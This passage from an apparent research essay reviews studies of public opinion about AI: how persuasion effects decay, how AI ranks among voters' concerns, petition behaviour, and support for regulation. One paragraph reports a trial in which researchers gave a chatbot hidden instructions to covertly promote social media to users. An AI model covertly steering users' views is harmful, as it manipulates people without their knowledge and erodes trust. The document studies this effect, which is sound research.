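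Two British studies followed people who had discussed a policy with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) questioned people again after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also tested human persuaders, including champion debaters, and questioned 2,782 people again after five to ten months. By then, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

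| Message | Time until second measurement | Share of first effect remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Television advertisements for a governor | 1 week | None |
| One climate message | 1 week | 32% |
| Three climate messages | 1 week | 83% |
| 18 survey experiments, average | 10 days | 44% |
| Newspaper opinion pieces | 30 days | 50% |
| Conversation with a chatbot | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Conversation with a chatbot | 5–10 months | 14% |
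| Conversation with a human persuader | 5–10 months | 5% |

The studies differ in subject and in how hard participants had to concentrate, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Effects seem to fade quickly at first and more slowly later. The opinion pieces, for example, kept 52% of their effect after ten days and lost almost nothing in the next 20.

Hardly any experiment on warnings about AI has questioned participants again later. Hoes and Gilardi, Menon and Zhang, AI Impacts and the Harvard organisers all seem not to have done so. The exception is Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, who showed political statements about AI and jobs to people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. About two months later, the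 researchers questioned 2,991 of the 11,418 participants again and found no difference between those who had read a statement and those who hadn't. But the follow-up was small enough that it would probably have missed an effect half the original size.

Reassurance fades too. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a trial in which 4,423 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions. Whenever social media came up, the chatbot told one group that it benefits mental health and gave the other a balanced account. While the instructions were active, the first group's views were 0.17 SD more favourable to social media. Three weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, the gap was 0.10 SD, and after nine weeks it was 0.03 SD and no longer significant. The trial wasn't registered in advance and tested praise instead of a warning, but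 it is one of the few experiments to track opinion about a popular technology's harms for months.

### Worried, but more worried about other things

Even an opinion that lasts may not matter much to the person who holds it. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet in various polls, including Seismic's, about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI.

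Concern and salience can differ this much because people can worry about one thing and still worry more about others. The Argument, an American magazine, found that a quarter of voters think humanity could go extinct but don't rank AI as an important issue. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

AI's ranking among public concerns rose in 2026, though how far depends on the question. Blue Rose Research (2026), an American polling firm, asked 8,559 people in January and found AI 29th of 39 issues, but it had gained more importance over the year than any other. Gizmodo notes that it had passed guns, climate change and abortion. Later in the year, the British firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third put AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. People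 asked about the next five years are more likely to name a danger they expect to grow, so this doesn't mean that a third would name AI as a top problem today.

Voters in the US midterm elections that November cared most about the economy, according to NBC exit polls reported in Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (2026). AI mattered to them more as a local issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that big majorities opposed building data centres in their community. This doesn't measure concern about AI itself, since someone can object to a data centre's electricity use or noise without fearing the software it runs. But it does show people taking a position on AI when a decision is local.

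AI may also come to matter more to people through problems they already rank highly. Futurion (2026), a Swedish think tank working with Seismic, found that Swedes consider war and terrorism, and crime and violence, the biggest problems in society and expect AI to make both worse. A politician could talk to these voters about AI without asking them to care about a new subject. But the debate would then be about crime, and the resulting law might have little to do with advanced AI.

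### Why worried people keep using a product

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They randomly chose who would leave from a group of users willing to do so for $102. Leaving freed about an hour a day, and people spent more time with friends and family and watched more television. Their reported well-being rose slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations, and they knew less about the news. About 80% said the break had been good for them. Most went back when the payments ended, but some weeks later they were using Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group.

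So people can benefit from leaving and still need money to do it. One explanation is habit, and another is that the amount they need depends on whether everyone else leaves too. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues tested this with American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks and $47 to give up Instagram if their friends stayed. When the plan included other students at their university giving it up as well, the average student would instead pay $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave TikTok and $10 for Instagram. The researchers estimated that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users would be better off if the platform didn't exist.

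A student with these preferences would ignore a campaign urging her to delete TikTok but would vote for a rule that closed it. Both choices are consistent because leaving alone is much worse for her than leaving with everyone else. The sums come from students and cover only four weeks, so they may not hold for adults or a permanent ban. They still help explain why Australia's ban was popular with parents while children kept logging in.

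Chatbots are only partly like this. People who quit don't lose a circle of friends, because a chatbot works just as well if none of their friends use it. But a student or employee who quits may fall behind classmates or colleagues who don't, and one person's quitting would not noticeably reduce the risk of catastrophe.

People can reasonably use AI and still ask for laws about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March. It found that 67% had used AI at least a few times in the past month and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate it, so at least 32% must have done both. Most people have good reason to refuse if a campaigner asks them to boycott chatbots, and their refusal is weak evidence of whether they believe the warning.

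### From opinion to action

Supporting a rule in a survey takes less effort than acting on that support. Battiston and colleagues invited participants to sign one of three petitions on Change.org, which called for policies to promote AI, protect workers from it, or do both. Nearly 43% said they would sign, but about 3% did, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would. The polling company allowed the link only at the end of the questionnaire, which must have reduced the number of signatures.

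The statements changed what people wanted more than what they were prepared to do. The table shows changes in percentage points compared with the 3,304 people who read no statement.

| Outcome | Optimistic statement | Balanced statement | Pessimistic statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants politicians to intervene (64% without a statement) | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
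| Willing to sign any petition (45% without a statement) | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement, the only one that resembles a warning, clearly increased demand for politicians to act but didn't make readers any more willing to act themselves. The 3.5-point fall after the balanced statement is small, but it suggests that a fair account of both sides may not bring people into the debate.

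People may act more readily if somebody asks them straight away, and anything they give, sign or write that day still counts if they later forget the message. In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and had either a chatbot or a professional fundraiser ask them to give some of it to Save the Children. The researchers told the chatbot to explain what each donation would achieve, which is an efficacy message. Compared with a control group, people who talked to the chatbot gave 21 pence more and those who talked to a fundraiser gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

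### Why AI hasn't split voters by party

Facts about nanotechnology pushed people with different values further apart. Battiston and colleagues found nearly the reverse with AI. The optimistic statement mostly swayed people who had started out pessimistic, and the warnings about jobs mostly swayed those who had started out optimistic. Left-wing and right-wing readers responded alike, and the results were similar in all three countries.

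Battiston and colleagues use this to explain why parties had said so little about AI. Politicians look for subjects that rally their own side against the other, and a statement that pulls everyone towards the middle doesn't do that. Nobody knows who will gain or lose from AI in the long run, so parties can't tell which voters to court. The traditional remedies don't fit well either, since the pessimistic statement raised support for redistribution no more than the optimistic one did.

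The experiment couldn't test what would happen if parties took opposite sides, because the politician in it was invented and had no party. Climate change became a partisan subject in the United States partly because prominent politicians took well-known positions on it. The data also date from 2024, before AI became more important to voters. In the Annenberg survey, majorities of both Democrats (77%) and Republicans (53%) thought the government had done too little, but the gap between them was already 24 points.

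### Support for rules without fear of catastrophe

People don't have to expect a disaster to want regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 83% of those who expected AI's impact to be very negative said the government had done too little, as did 57% of those who expected equal amounts of good and harm. Among those who expected a very positive impact, 43% agreed, though that group had only about 90 people, so the figure could be off by ten points either way. The Engagious groups also supported rules whether or not they feared catastrophe.

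In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested support for AI rules among 14,239 people in seven countries, including Brazil and China. Participants repeatedly chose between two invented proposals whose features, such as whether the aim was safety or innovation, varied at random. Proposals aimed at safety were chosen about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%. People who saw AI as risky preferred safety more strongly, but political ideology made no difference. Fear therefore increases support for rules, but people can support them without it.

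### Does the support survive opposition?

Pollsters can test support for a policy by including an argument against it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll that did this with 1,007 likely voters. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and preferred them to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. Across eight wordings, support for government oversight ranged from 59% to 78%. The institute campaigns for AI regulation and chose the alternatives, and its "no regulation" option put all responsibility on users, which few people would like.

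Support for harsher measures depended more on the alternative offered. When the choice was between banning a local data centre and building it with no rules for AI, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was building it with safeguards, 38% did. Many people who seem to want a ban may want rules instead, so a poll that offers only a ban or no rules will overstate support for a ban.

Battiston and colleagues' optimistic statement is a better test of opposition, because the researchers assigned it at random. The statement argued that AI would bring productivity and new jobs. It cut demand for intervention by only 2.6 points, so a majority still wanted intervention. But opinions newly formed by a warning may be more fragile. In *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022), news reports on climate science made Americans' beliefs more accurate and increased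 their support for government action. Both effects faded, and sceptical opinion articles could cancel them.

Questions that mention a policy's drawbacks are a harder test of support, but polls on AI rarely include them. The Quinnipiac question on safety standards mentioned slower development, but most people would barely notice that. None of these polls seems to have named anything that respondents themselves would have to pay or give up.

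Support for a proposal can fall after opponents name a cost, as happened in California in 2012. In September, a poll found that 61% of voters supported requiring labels on genetically modified food and 25% opposed it. Seed and food companies then spent about $46 million, roughly five times as much as supporters, on a campaign that warned of higher grocery bills. In November the proposal lost by 51.4% to 48.6%. Voters may have had other objections, and a single vote can't show how often this happens. But a law on AI would probably meet organised opposition too. Trippenbach and colleagues note that several American political funds already exist to help elect legislators who are reluctant to regulate AI.
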